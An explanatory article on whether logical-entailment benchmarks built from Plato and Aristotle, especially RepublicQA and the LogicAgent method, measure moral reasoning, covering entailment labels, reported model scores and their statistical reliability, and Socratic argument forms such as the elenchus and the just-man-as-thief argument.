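# Can logical-entailment benchmarks built from classical philosophy measure moral reasoning?

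## What is an entailment benchmark?

An entailment benchmark is a test of deductive reasoning. Each question, or item, consists of a few premises and one further statement, and the test-taker must decide whether the statement follows from the premises, conflicts with them, or does neither. The test-takers are now mostly large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The benchmark's makers decide the right answer to each item, called the gold label, beforehand. A model's score is the share of items on which it gives the gold label.

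Many of these benchmarks use arbitrary subject matter, such as the colour of someone called Dave or whether a sea eel is an eel. A few use moral and political material. The main example is RepublicQA, from *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose items come from classical philosophical writing on subjects such as justice and knowledge. A high score on such a test does not necessarily show that a model reasons well about justice.

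Whether the score supports that reading depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the task a model performs from the phenomenon the score should represent. In GSM8K, the task is to answer school maths word problems and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. When the material is moral, readers are likely to assume the phenomenon is moral competence, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and reach a judgement for good reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) score language models on roughly these abilities, and also on recognising when information is missing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts competence with moral performance,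 which is just producing acceptable answers, for whatever reason.

### Validity and soundness

Take a short moral argument:

- Every lawful act is just.
- Selling captives into slavery was a lawful act in ancient Athens.
- Therefore, selling captives into slavery in ancient Athens was just.

The argument is valid because its two premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. But the first premise is false, because a law can permit a wrong. (Thrasymachus comes close to asserting the premise in the first book of Plato's *Republic*.) The argument is therefore unsound, since a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true.

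Validity depends on form. The slavery argument has the form "Every A is B; x is A; therefore x is B", which is valid whatever terms replace A, B and x. Invalidity is harder to notice when the premises and conclusion are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example from the time of Pope John Paul II: every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope. The argument is invalid because a gardener who lived at the Vatican would fit the premises just as well without being a pope.

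An entailment benchmark tests only for validity. To do well on an item, a model has to take the premises as given, even if it would reject them in another setting, and it earns no credit for pointing out that a premise is false.

### Writing the form down

Sentences with the same grammar can have different logical forms. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" entails that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck", another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not entail that Clinton is a duck. Logicians avoid this problem by using artificial languages in which the logical form is always visible. The standard one is first-order logic.

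"Every just ruler serves the ruled" becomes

∀x ((Ruler(x) ∧ Just(x)) → ServesRuled(x))

which reads: for every x, if x is a ruler and x is just, then x serves the ruled. "Some ruler is not just" becomes

∃x (Ruler(x) ∧ ¬Just(x))

or: there is an x such that x is a ruler and x is not just. The capitalised words are predicates, which stand for properties. A particular person gets a name in place of the x, as in Ruler(callias).

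The translation rules that Zhang and colleagues use turn moral words such as "just", "good" and "harmful" into predicates like any others, so Just(a) ascribes a property to an action a. If we replaced Just with Blue throughout an item, the same conclusions would follow, with Blue in place of Just, because the predicate carries only as much of the meaning of justice as the premises state.

### The three labels

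Most current entailment benchmarks use the labels True, False and Uncertain. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, state the rule exactly. Call the premises φ₁ to φₙ and the statement ψ. Then the label is

- **True** if φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable
- **False** if φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ∧ ψ is unsatisfiable
- **Uncertain** in every other case.

A set of formulas is unsatisfiable when no situation, under any interpretation of the predicates, makes them all true. So True means the premises cannot all be true while the statement is false, and False means the premises and the statement cannot all be true.

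The label names can be misleading. "True" means "entailed by these premises", so the conclusion about Athenian slavery would be labeled "True". "False" means that the premises rule the statement out, which is a stronger claim than that it does not follow from them.

Ni and colleagues also check first that the premises are consistent with one another. If they are not, no situation makes them all true, so both tests succeed automatically and every statement counts as both True and False.

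Here is a set of premises that will serve for all three labels:

1. Every just ruler serves the ruled.
2. Callias is a ruler.
3. Callias does not serve the ruled.

They are consistent, since a city with one bad ruler called Callias would make all of them true.

The statement "Callias is not just" is labeled True if its opposite, that Callias is just, contradicts the premises. If Callias is just, then he is a just ruler by premise 2 and serves the ruled by premise 1, which contradicts premise 3. The label is therefore True.

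The statement "Every ruler is just" is labeled False. Callias is a ruler, so if it were true, he would be just, which would lead to the same contradiction with premise 3.

The last statement is "Callias serves his own interest". If Callias pockets the taxes, the premises and the statement are both true. If he rules to please a foreign king and gains nothing by it, the premises are still true but the statement is false. These two cases are enough to show that neither test succeeds, so the label is Uncertain.

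### What follows and what readers think follows

Many readers would object to that last label, because in ordinary conversation most people would infer that a ruler who does not serve the ruled is probably serving himself. A large, older family of tests, called natural language inference, counts such likely conclusions as inferences. Its three labels, entailment, contradiction and neutral, look like True, False and Uncertain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) traces the task to a challenge in 2005. The three-way choice was introduced in 2008, and two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018), made it standard.

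The important difference is where the labels come from. In natural language inference, annotators read the text and record what they think follows. The linguist Christopher Manning proposed in 2006 that the standard should be what an awake, careful and moderately informed person "would be happy to infer" when free to use background knowledge.

That standard accepts many inferences that strict entailment excludes. A reader infers from "Tom is thin" that Tom is not overweight. This inference depends on what the words mean, and a logician would have to add the premise that nothing thin is overweight to make it formally valid. A reader also infers from "Some students managed to pass the exam" that some did not. This inference is less secure, because the first sentence is still true if every student passed. It assumes that a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

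*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this contrast as deductive versus defeasible inference. A defeasible conclusion is only probable, and a new fact can overturn it. Someone who learns about the foreign king will drop the guess that Callias serves himself. But as long as the three premises hold, no new fact about Callias can overturn the conclusion "Callias is not just."

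Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the annotators' method "entailment by democracy". They accept it as a way to study how people use language, but object that it provides no standard of correctness. Psychologists have documented systematic reasoning errors in most people, including experts. If annotators share an error, the gold label will contain it, and a model could score well by making the same mistake. A majority vote seems unlikely to protect against an error that the majority makes, though how much damage this does will vary with the dataset.

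Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreement among annotators persists when more annotators are added, and that noise around a single correct answer cannot explain it, as recounted in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain* (2026). *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) concludes that this variation is inherent in how people understand language, and that researchers should look for the ambiguities behind it.

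Some recent work in this tradition uses a standard much closer to strict entailment. The instructions to annotators in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with Hebrew, reserve "entailment" for statements that must be true given the premise, and specify that "sounds likely" is not enough. An annotator following them would mark the guess about Callias as neutral. That label would still depend on a person's judgement, whereas labels in a first-order benchmark can in principle be proved.

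### Just, unjust and not just

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle compares "Callias is just", "Callias is not just" and "Callias is unjust". A test about justice has to distinguish the last two.

"Callias is just" and "Callias is not just" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "Callias is just" and "Callias is unjust" are contraries, so they cannot both be true, but they can both be false. A newborn baby, for example, is presumably neither just nor unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) makes the same point about "good" and "bad", using the example of an act that is neither.

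The distinction changes gold labels. The table gives the right label for each statement, depending on what the premises establish. It assumes the further premise that nothing is both just and unjust.

| The premises establish that | "Callias is just" | "Callias is not just" | "Callias is unjust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callias is just | True | False | False |
| Callias is not just | False | True | Uncertain |
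| Callias is unjust | False | True | True |

The three premises about rulers belong in the middle row because they entail that Callias is not just but do not entail that he is unjust. The further premise is necessary because a first-order prover treats Just and Unjust as unrelated predicates until some premise connects them. Without such a premise, the prover cannot even derive "not just" from "unjust".

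The correct label can depend on what "unjust" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes the linguist Otto Jespersen, who held that "unjust" generally implies the opposite of "just", not merely its absence. It also reports Krifka's 2007 argument that words such as "unhappy" literally mean no more than "not happy", and that hearers supply the stronger sense from context. If the same goes for "unjust", the Uncertain in the table becomes True. The entry favors the traditional view, as do Zhang and colleagues, who treat "just" and "unjust" as contraries. Whoever writes the gold label has to choose between these views. If the label follows the traditional one, a model whose answer fits Krifka's view will be marked wrong without having made a mistake in logic.

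Whole sentences can be contraries too. "Every man is just" and "No man is just" are both false of a city with one just man and one unjust man. The contradictory of "Every man is just" is the weaker "Not every man is just". In first-order notation, the two contraries become ∀x (Man(x) → Just(x)) and ∀x (Man(x) → ¬Just(x)). If there are no men, both formulas are true because nothing meets the "if" condition, so they are no longer contraries. Zhang and colleagues therefore check that the things in question exist before accepting a pair of sentences as contrary.

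### Earlier logic benchmarks

RepublicQA follows a series of benchmarks released from about 2020 onwards. In ProofWriter and ProntoQA, a program generates artificial English from formal rules ("If someone is young and round then they are kind"). ProntoQA has only the labels True and False. For FOLIO, people wrote the sentences, starting from Wikipedia pages, and paired them with translations into first-order logic. ProverQA (2025) has a harder portion whose items take six to nine reasoning steps.

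Formal translations allow gold labels to be checked by machine. When Ni and colleagues ran FOLIO's 203 validation items through an automatic theorem prover, it confirmed the labels of 154 items as they stood and 10 more after automatic repairs to the formulas. The other 39 needed human review. Ni and colleagues put the share of probable label errors at only 1.5 per cent. The faults they describe in the formulas include unbalanced brackets, misspellings and inconsistent names.

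## What does RepublicQA contain, and how do models score on it?

RepublicQA comes from a research group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *From Ambiguity to Verdict*, posted on 29 September 2025, along with LogicAgent, a procedure that takes a language model through a fixed series of logical steps. A revised version of the paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference in computational linguistics, as *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework*. That month, the group also released a successor to LogicAgent, with scores for two more models.

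Each item pairs a passage of English prose containing the premises, called the context, with a question of the form "Is the statement X correct?" One of the statements is "The just man turns out to be a thief", from the first book of the *Republic*. Socrates gets Polemarchus to agree that whoever is good at guarding something is also good at stealing it, so if justice is a skill at keeping money safe, the just man is a kind of thief. The context for this item includes the premise that some people who have a skill may also be able to perform its opposite.

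### How the group made the items

Zhang and colleagues extracted the statements and contexts from the philosophical texts by hand, and two graduate students annotated them. The paper describes this as a multi-stage review with cross-validation but does not report how often the students agreed. That figure would have been useful because RepublicQA's labels depend on the judgement of the people who wrote and checked them, whereas ProverQA's makers verified theirs with an automatic prover.

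The gold label is Uncertain for 37.5 per cent of the items, so a system that always gave that answer would score 37.5 per cent, which is a useful baseline. Zhang and colleagues say that this share reflects the nature of philosophical reasoning, in which definite conclusions are hard to reach. That seems doubtful, because whoever writes an item decides whether its premises contain enough to settle the statement.

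The RepublicQA paper presents the benchmark mostly as a test of logical reasoning. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks vary the logical complexity of items (how many steps a conclusion takes) but neglect semantic complexity, meaning abstract words, ambiguity and opposing points of view. RepublicQA is meant to have both. Morality comes up in an appendix, which describes the benchmark as assessing the ability to engage with "moral and ethical reasoning", along with abstract concepts and classical patterns of argument. The paper reports no separate measure of moral reasoning, and the reasoning a model writes out does not affect its score.

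### 200 items or 600?

The 2025 version describes 200 items, all from the *Republic*. The revised version reports 600 items on 61 topics and adds Aristotle's *Metaphysics* and *Nicomachean Ethics* as sources. AI4SS's *LogicAgent* code repository also lists 600 entries in its data file, so a larger set seems to exist.

The revised paper adds 400 items, some of them from Aristotle, but repeats the accuracies reported for the 200-item version, including the headline gain of 6.25 points over the best earlier method. It also repeats the text statistics and the word counts, which list 1,308 occurrences of "justice" and 670 of "soul". The new items would almost certainly have changed those counts. The ethics statement still describes the benchmark as derived entirely from the *Republic*.

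The published accuracies suggest that the models answered a set of 200 items rather than 600. Every RepublicQA accuracy that the group has published (74.0, 66.5, 82.5 and so on) is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is what each item is worth in a set of 200. With 600 items, each would be worth a sixth of a point, and only about one score in three would be a multiple of half a point.

One error analysis, however, appears to use 600 RepublicQA items, while the accuracies appear to use 200. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the RepublicQA errors of a system that scored 81.5 per cent, putting 59.5 per cent of them in one category and 36.0 per cent in another. That score means 37 errors on 200 items or 111 on 600. No whole number of errors out of 37 gives 36.0 per cent, but 40 out of 111 does, and 66 out of 111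 gives 59.5 per cent. It's hard to see how both item counts could be right without some explanation that the papers leave out.

### What the difficulty measures measure

Zhang and colleagues support their claim about semantic complexity with statistics on the text. The main one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs in order to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

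RepublicQA comes out at 11.94. The authors call this college-level, though it corresponds to about the last year of US secondary school.

The formula does not measure meaning. In short words, the central question of Plato's *Euthyphro* is "Do the gods love an act since it is good, or is it good since they love it?" This sentence has eighteen one-syllable words, so its grade is 3.2. "The municipal swimming pool closes on alternate Wednesdays during the winter" has a grade of 11.2, close to RepublicQA's average.

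One of the statistics on vocabulary variety, MTLD, is roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. It is 74.8 for RepublicQA and 34.8 for ProverQA, the next highest. This is decent evidence that RepublicQA's sentences don't come from a template, but MTLD doesn't measure how hard the reasoning is.

RepublicQA has the most difficult prose, so models should score lowest on it if harder prose makes questions harder. The table compares reading grade with the accuracy of two models that answered the questions without any special method.

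| Benchmark | Reading grade | Distinct words | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 1.25 | 61 | 59.2 | 47.8 |
| FOLIO | 6.62 | 1,021 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| ProntoQA | 6.78 | 69 | 82.0 | 60.6 |
| ProverQA (hard items) | 8.44 | 2,453 | 39.6 | 58.0 |
| RepublicQA | 11.94 | 4,070 | 68.5 | 74.0 |

RepublicQA is the easiest of the five benchmarks for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Qwen2.5-32B it is the second easiest, after ProntoQA, which has only two labels, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

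The share of items whose statement has a usable contrary is a better candidate for a logical measure. For example, the contrary of "every repayment is just" is "every repayment is unjust". Zhang and colleagues put this share at 70 per cent for RepublicQA, 30 per cent for FOLIO and 13 per cent for ProverQA. The contrary does not affect the gold label, but a careless reasoner can mistake it for the contradictory, and Zhang and colleagues found that models were less accurate on these items.

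RepublicQA items average 16.2 logical steps by the paper's count. The same count gives 25.7 for ProverQA's six-to-nine-step items, so "step" must mean something different in the two figures for ProverQA.

 

It is unclear what the figure counts, but it is not the length of the shortest proof. Even an official step count can mislead. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) finds that in 54 per cent of ProverQA's hard problems, the conclusion can be proved from fewer premises than the reasoning chain cites.

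The paper's strongest evidence for a link between difficult language and difficult logic is a breakdown of RepublicQA results by number of reasoning steps. Accuracy falls from 42.9 per cent at four steps to 31.3 at five and zero at six, while the reading grade rises from 13.0 to 17.7. Because the steps and the reading grade rise together, the breakdown cannot separate their effects on accuracy. The groups may also be tiny, since the simplest fractions that give the first two percentages are 3/7 and 5/16, and a zero could come from a single item.

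### The semiotic square

LogicAgent takes its central idea from Algirdas Julien Greimas, a linguist who analysed meaning as a structure of oppositions. His semiotic square starts from a pair of contraries and adds the contradictory of each. For the statement "Repaying a debt is always just", which the authors use as an example, the four corners are:

- **S₁**, the statement: every repayment of a debt is just.
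- **S₂**, its contrary: every repayment of a debt is unjust.
- **¬S₁**, the contradictory of S₁: some repayment of a debt is not just.
- **¬S₂**, the contradictory of S₂: some repayment of a debt is not unjust.

Suppose there is at least one repayment and nothing is both just and unjust. Then S₁ entails ¬S₂, because if every repayment is just, any repayment we pick is not unjust. Likewise, S₂ entails ¬S₁. We can therefore check a model's answers at the corners against one another, since a model that accepts both S₁ and S₂ has made a mistake.

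### How LogicAgent uses it

LogicAgent works in three stages. Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate them with a context based on Socrates' reply to Cephalus in the first book of the *Republic*. In this context, returning borrowed money in ordinary circumstances is just. Returning a borrowed weapon to an owner who has become mentally unstable enables harm to innocent people, and no action that enables such harm is just. Both actions repay a debt.

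In the semantic structuring stage, the model writes out the four corners of the square, each in English and in first-order logic. In the logical reasoning stage, it translates the context into formal premises, plans a proof and carries it out. It does this for both S₁ and ¬S₁. The weapon case proves ¬S₁, since returning the weapon is a repayment that is not just, so ¬S₁ is True and S₁ is False.

The reflective verification stage compares the two verdicts. If they are opposites, LogicAgent accepts the verdict on S₁, which in this case is False. If both are Uncertain, it answers Uncertain. If only one is Uncertain, the model rereads both lines of reasoning and chooses between the verdicts. LogicAgent uses the contrary S₂ only when S₁ and ¬S₁ receive the same definite verdict, which is impossible if the premises are consistent. When the model has judged both True, it evaluates S₂. If S₂ is also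 True, it concludes that S₁ is False.

The language model does all of this itself. The only logical software involved is a grammar checker, which confirms that the formulas are well formed but cannot detect a bad translation. For example, one square passed validation even though the model proposed "The just man turns out to be a guardian" as the contrary of "The just man turns out to be a thief". These are not contraries, because the same man could be both, which is roughly Socrates' point. The accompanying formula didn't match the proposed sentence either, since it meant that no just man is a guardian.

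On the same item, the model first labeled the statement Uncertain and its contradictory True. On rereading, it identified the Uncertain label as the mistake, and LogicAgent answered False.

### From square to hexagon

The 2026 successor, HexLogicAgent, keeps the three stages and replaces the square with a hexagon. The two new positions are "some repayments are just and some are not" and "either all repayments are just or none are". In the weapon example, the premises establish the first, which rules out both "all" and "none".

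The change also fixes a weakness in the earlier rules, which listed "some repayment is just" and "some repayment is not just" as candidate contraries, subject to a further check. Zhang and colleagues now prove that they are not contraries, since both are true when some repayments are just and others are not. However, the hexagon uses "not just" where the square had "unjust", so it has no separate place for an act that is neither just nor unjust.

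The extra machinery is slow. HexLogicAgent takes about 94 seconds per item, while a direct answer takes less than one.

### The scores

The table gives RepublicQA accuracies in per cent. The GPT-4o column comes from the 2025 paper, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek columns from the July 2026 paper, and the Qwen2.5 figures from both. A dash means there is no reported score.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step before answering. Tree-of-Thought, Cumulative Reasoning and DetermLR explore or refine several lines of reasoning. Logic-LM uses the model to translate the item into formal logic, then passes the result to a solver. In SymbCoT and Aristotle, the model does the reasoning itself, using logical notation.

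| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 75.0 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 69.5 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 71.0 | 57.0 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| DetermLR | – | 71.5 | 72.5 | 66.0 |
| Logic-LM | 73.5 | 70.0 | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| SymbCoT | 80.5 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
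| Aristotle | 82.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| LogicAgent | 87.0 | 82.5 | 76.5 | 79.5 |
| HexLogicAgent | – | 86.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 |

The group's own methods score highest for every model. When both models use LogicAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 beats the older Qwen2.5-32B on all four other benchmarks, by 20 points on ProofWriter. Oddly, it scores 3 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B on RepublicQA, and 5 points lower when both use HexLogicAgent.

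Step-by-step reasoning has a similar effect. It raises DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 47.8 to 87.2 per cent on ProofWriter and from 64.2 to 79.9 on FOLIO, but lowers it from 74.0 to 66.5 on RepublicQA. Qwen3-30B-A3B also scores lower on RepublicQA when it reasons step by step. One possible reason is that some gold labels do not match what the premises entail, in which case more careful deduction would lower the score.

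Logic-LM and SymbCoT score so low with the two newer models that something has probably gone wrong. Their scores are close to the 37.5 per cent that a system would get by always answering Uncertain, and Logic-LM with DeepSeek-V3.2 gets exactly that. A solver that received unusable translations might well produce such scores. But SymbCoT scores 91.3 per cent on ProofWriter with the same model, so the failure would have to be specific to RepublicQA.

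Zhang and colleagues also tested their systems with individual parts removed. Without the square, LogicAgent on Qwen2.5-32B drops from 82.5 to 76.5 per cent, and without the planning step it drops to 72.0. Removing the English text and leaving only the formulas causes the largest drop, to 55.5. The same change lowers HexLogicAgent to 40.0 on both newer models. Removing only the formulas lowers scores much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit assumptions and shifting definitions in philosophical prose, which formulas do not fully capture.

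Most of HexLogicAgent's errors with DeepSeek-V3.2 involve the Uncertain label. In 59.5 per cent of them, the model answered Uncertain when the gold label was True or False, and in 36.0 per cent it answered True or False when the gold label was Uncertain. The model hardly ever confused True with False.

### How much of this could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the items its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). LogicAgent's 82.5 per cent on 200 items gives

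√(0.825 × 0.175 / 200) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, roughly 5 points either way, so the score is compatible with anything from 77 to 88 per cent. With 600 items the margin would be 3 points. Both figures assume that the items are independent of one another. Items that share a topic or a passage probably are not, which would make the real margin wider.

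HexLogicAgent scores 2 points higher than LogicAgent on both Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference of four items out of 200. Both methods answered the same items, so the comparison depends on the items that only one of them got right. The papers don't give that breakdown. The evidence for HexLogicAgent would be strongest if it corrected four errors and introduced none, but two equally good methods would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. If it corrected ten and introduced six, equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

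The gain on Qwen2.5-32B is larger, at eight items, and all three models improve. This is some evidence that the hexagon helps, but it is weaker than three separate tests would provide, because the models answered the same items.

LogicAgent's advantage over a direct answer is easier to trust, at least on GPT-4o, where it is 13 points, or 26 of 200 items. Chance would be an unlikely explanation even in the least favourable case, in which LogicAgent corrected all 52 errors in the direct answers and made 26 new ones.

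Besides chance, prompts that suit the material could explain part of LogicAgent's lead. The same group made the benchmark and the method, and it seems to have written the prompts with RepublicQA in mind. The translation prompt includes an instruction to focus on premises about obligation, justice and moral norms, and the worked example in the prompt for the square is about repaying debts. The competing methods are general-purpose.

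### Newer models

DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, appears to be the most recent model with a published RepublicQA score, and there appear to be no scores from outside the group that built the benchmark. The table also provides little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer, since the direct answers took less than a second each. Zhang and colleagues leave combining their method with such "thinking" models to future work.

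## What kinds of argument do philosophical dialogues contain?

Zhang and colleagues took most of RepublicQA's premises from Plato's *Republic*, which rarely sets out premises explicitly. The book is a long conversation that Socrates retells the next day. In Book I he mostly asks questions, and the steps of his arguments become claims only when somebody answers "yes". The speakers hedge, interrupt and change their definitions. Cephalus leaves for a sacrifice soon after Socrates finds a difficulty in his view of debts. To turn this conversation into entailment items, somebody has to decide which remarks count as premises.

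### The elenchus

Many of Socrates' arguments follow a pattern that scholars call the elenchus, from a Greek word for refutation. Most recent debate about it goes back to an article that Gregory Vlastos published in 1983. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), a survey of that debate, gives Vlastos's account in five steps:

1. Socrates' partner asserts a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets the partner to agree to some further premises, Q.
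3. Socrates argues from Q and does not argue for it.
4. Socrates argues, and the partner agrees, that Q entails not-p.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that p is false.

The partner must say what he really believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, he also judges the outcome, even when there is an audience.

In Plato's *Charmides*, for example, the young Charmides proposes that temperance is restraint. He then agrees that temperance is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. He and Socrates conclude that temperance is not restraint.

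This conclusion does follow from the two things Charmides agreed to. But his three claims are:

- **p**: Temperance is restraint.
- **q**: Temperance is always fine.
- **r**: Restraint is not always fine.

Charmides cannot consistently hold that temperance is restraint, that temperance is always fine, and that restraint is sometimes not fine. Any two of these claims entail that the third is false. He could have kept the first two and decided that restraint is always fine, or kept the first and third and decided that temperance sometimes isn't fine.

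Vlastos's "problem of the elenchus" is that Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it is inconsistent with premises for which he has given no reason. According to Potter's *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, Vlastos did not call the method a reductio ad absurdum because a reductio would have to derive the contradiction from the partner's first assertion alone. Socrates needs further assertions as well, so the contradiction shows only that the assertions cannot all be true.

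An entailment item covers step 4 and nothing after it. "Temperance is restraint" is False given q and r, and "Restraint is always fine" is True given p and q. Both labels are correct, but neither establishes what temperance is. If all three of Charmides' beliefs were used as premises, they would be inconsistent, and every statement would count as both True and False.

### Which belief is false?

Vlastos's solution was to credit Socrates with two assumptions:

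- **(A)** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- **(B)** Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

Suppose Socrates had a false moral belief. By (A), he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which (B) seems to rule out. All his moral beliefs would therefore be true. Since Socrates believes the premises in Q, p has to be the false one. His evidence for both assumptions is how his past conversations have gone.

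Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found a gap in this derivation. (A) allows the true beliefs to be about anything, while (B) only covers moral beliefs. Socrates might therefore have a false moral belief that conflicts only with his non-moral beliefs, and his moral beliefs would still be consistent with one another. Brickhouse and Smith also doubt that past conversations could support (A), because an elenchus shows that beliefs are inconsistent but not which ones are true. They add that a false belief can be consistent with a true one, as "Socrates can fly" is with "Socrates is married to Xanthippe".

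Richard Kraut replied to Vlastos that there is no special problem here, because every argument has undefended premises. Some premises, he argued, are compelling enough to use without support, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. In response, Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* provides evidence for (A). He now thought that in the earlier dialogues Socrates simply picks premises so reasonable that his partners won't drop them to save their thesis.

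Hugh Benson thinks Socrates is testing whether his partner has the knowledge he claims to have. Someone who knows what courage is should at least have consistent beliefs about it. If the partner's beliefs are inconsistent, he lacks that knowledge, and Socrates needn't work out which belief is false.

Kraut seems right that an argument can prove something from undefended premises. But then the strength of an elenchus depends on how plausible its premises are, which a gold label doesn't record. If Benson is right, an elenchus mainly shows that a person doesn't know what he thought he knew. Labeling a statement about courage True, False or Uncertain doesn't record that either.

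### How the just man becomes a thief

Polemarchus defends the view that justice means benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates points out that medicine is useful in illness and navigation at sea, and asks what justice is useful for. Polemarchus eventually answers that a just man is the best partner for keeping money safe.

The thief argument comes next, at 333e–334b. (These numbers refer to the pages of a standard Greek edition, and most translations print them in the margin.) In Paul Shorey's translation of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates starts with three comparisons. The fighter who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one. The man who is best at guarding against a disease is also best at spreading it unnoticed. And the man who is good at stealing a march on the enemy is a good guardian of an army. Socrates then generalises, and the argument runs:

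1. Whoever is skilled at guarding something is skilled at stealing it.
2. The just man is skilled at guarding money.
3. So the just man is skilled at stealing money. (From 1 and 2)
4. Whoever is skilled at stealing money is a kind of thief.
5. So the just man is a kind of thief. (From 3 and 4)

Socrates never states premise 4, but he needs it. The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. By premise 2, any just man is skilled at guarding money. By premise 1, he is therefore skilled at stealing it, and by premise 4, he is a kind of thief.

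All three premises are open to doubt. Premise 1 is a general rule based on three examples, which don't entail it. The premise goes from guarding to stealing, but in Shorey's translation two of the examples go the other way, the boxing example from attack to defence and the army example from stealing to guarding.

Premise 4 rests on a confusion between an ability and its use. McAleer (2020), in his introduction *Plato's Republic*, compares the just man to a computer expert who is good at protecting a network because he would be good at hacking into it. Such an expert may never have hacked into anything. We could defend premise 4 by taking "a kind of thief" to mean only "someone who could steal well", but then the conclusion is no longer shocking.

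Premise 2 depends on the assumption that justice is a craft like medicine. Polemarchus never questions this assumption, but McAleer thinks he should have rejected it, because a doctor's skill is morally neutral, being equally good for healing and for poisoning, while justice is not neutral. On McAleer's reconstruction, the conclusion that a just person is a kind of thief follows from this assumption together with Polemarchus' definition of justice. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to give up at least one of the two, but could keep the definition.

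Polemarchus does keep it. When Socrates asks whether this is what he meant, Polemarchus answers "No, by Zeus", says he no longer knows what he meant, but repeats that justice benefits friends and harms enemies. Nobody in the conversation believes that just men are thieves. If we add that there is at least one just man and that no just man is a thief, the premises become inconsistent. So the absurd conclusion is a reason to reject 1, 2 or 4, although we can't tell which from the argument. McAleer suspects that Plato left the mistake for his readers to find.

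Polemarchus also answers carefully along the way. In the English version on Ellopos, which is close to RepublicQA's wording, he responds to the claim that the just man is good at stealing money by saying "That is implied in the argument," which grants only that the claim follows. An item with premises 1, 2 and 4 as its context would be labeled True, although LogicAgent answered False on RepublicQA's version.

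A page later, Polemarchus accepts the conclusion of a similar argument. Harming a horse makes it worse as a horse, so harming a man must make him worse in the virtue proper to men, which is justice. A just man can't make others unjust by being just. So it is never just to harm anyone. Shorey points out in a note in the Perseids edition that the argument uses an ambiguity in *aretē*, the Greek word for both virtue and excellence. A man with a broken leg is in worse condition, but he isn't obviously less just. This argument looks no stronger than the one about the thief, yet Polemarchus says he is ready to fight for its conclusion.

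### Does the main argument change the subject?

The philosopher David Sachs raised a similar charge of ambiguity against the *Republic* as a whole. His 1963 article, "A Fallacy in Plato's Republic", is about what he called the work's main argument, which is supposed to show that just people are happier than unjust ones. In the opening, which *a community of parts* (2023) reproduces, Sachs complained that recent writers had mostly avoided discussing this argument in detail.

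Thrasymachus claims in Book I that injustice pays, and Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus press Socrates for a better answer in Book II. They have ordinary justice in mind. *Fallacy or Enthymeme?* (2005) describes it as the character of someone who avoids murder, theft and fraud, pays his debts and obeys the law. In Book IV, however, Socrates defines justice as the right order among three parts of the soul: reason, spirit and appetite. He goes on to argue that people with well-ordered souls are happier. In first-order logic, the gap looks like this:

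∀x (WellOrdered(x) → Happier(x))

therefore ∀x (OrdinarilyJust(x) → Happier(x))

Plato's argument about justice is invalid because nothing in it connects the two kinds of justice, having a well-ordered soul and being just in the ordinary sense. According to *Minding the Gap* (2005), he has to show that everyone who is just in either sense is also just in the other.

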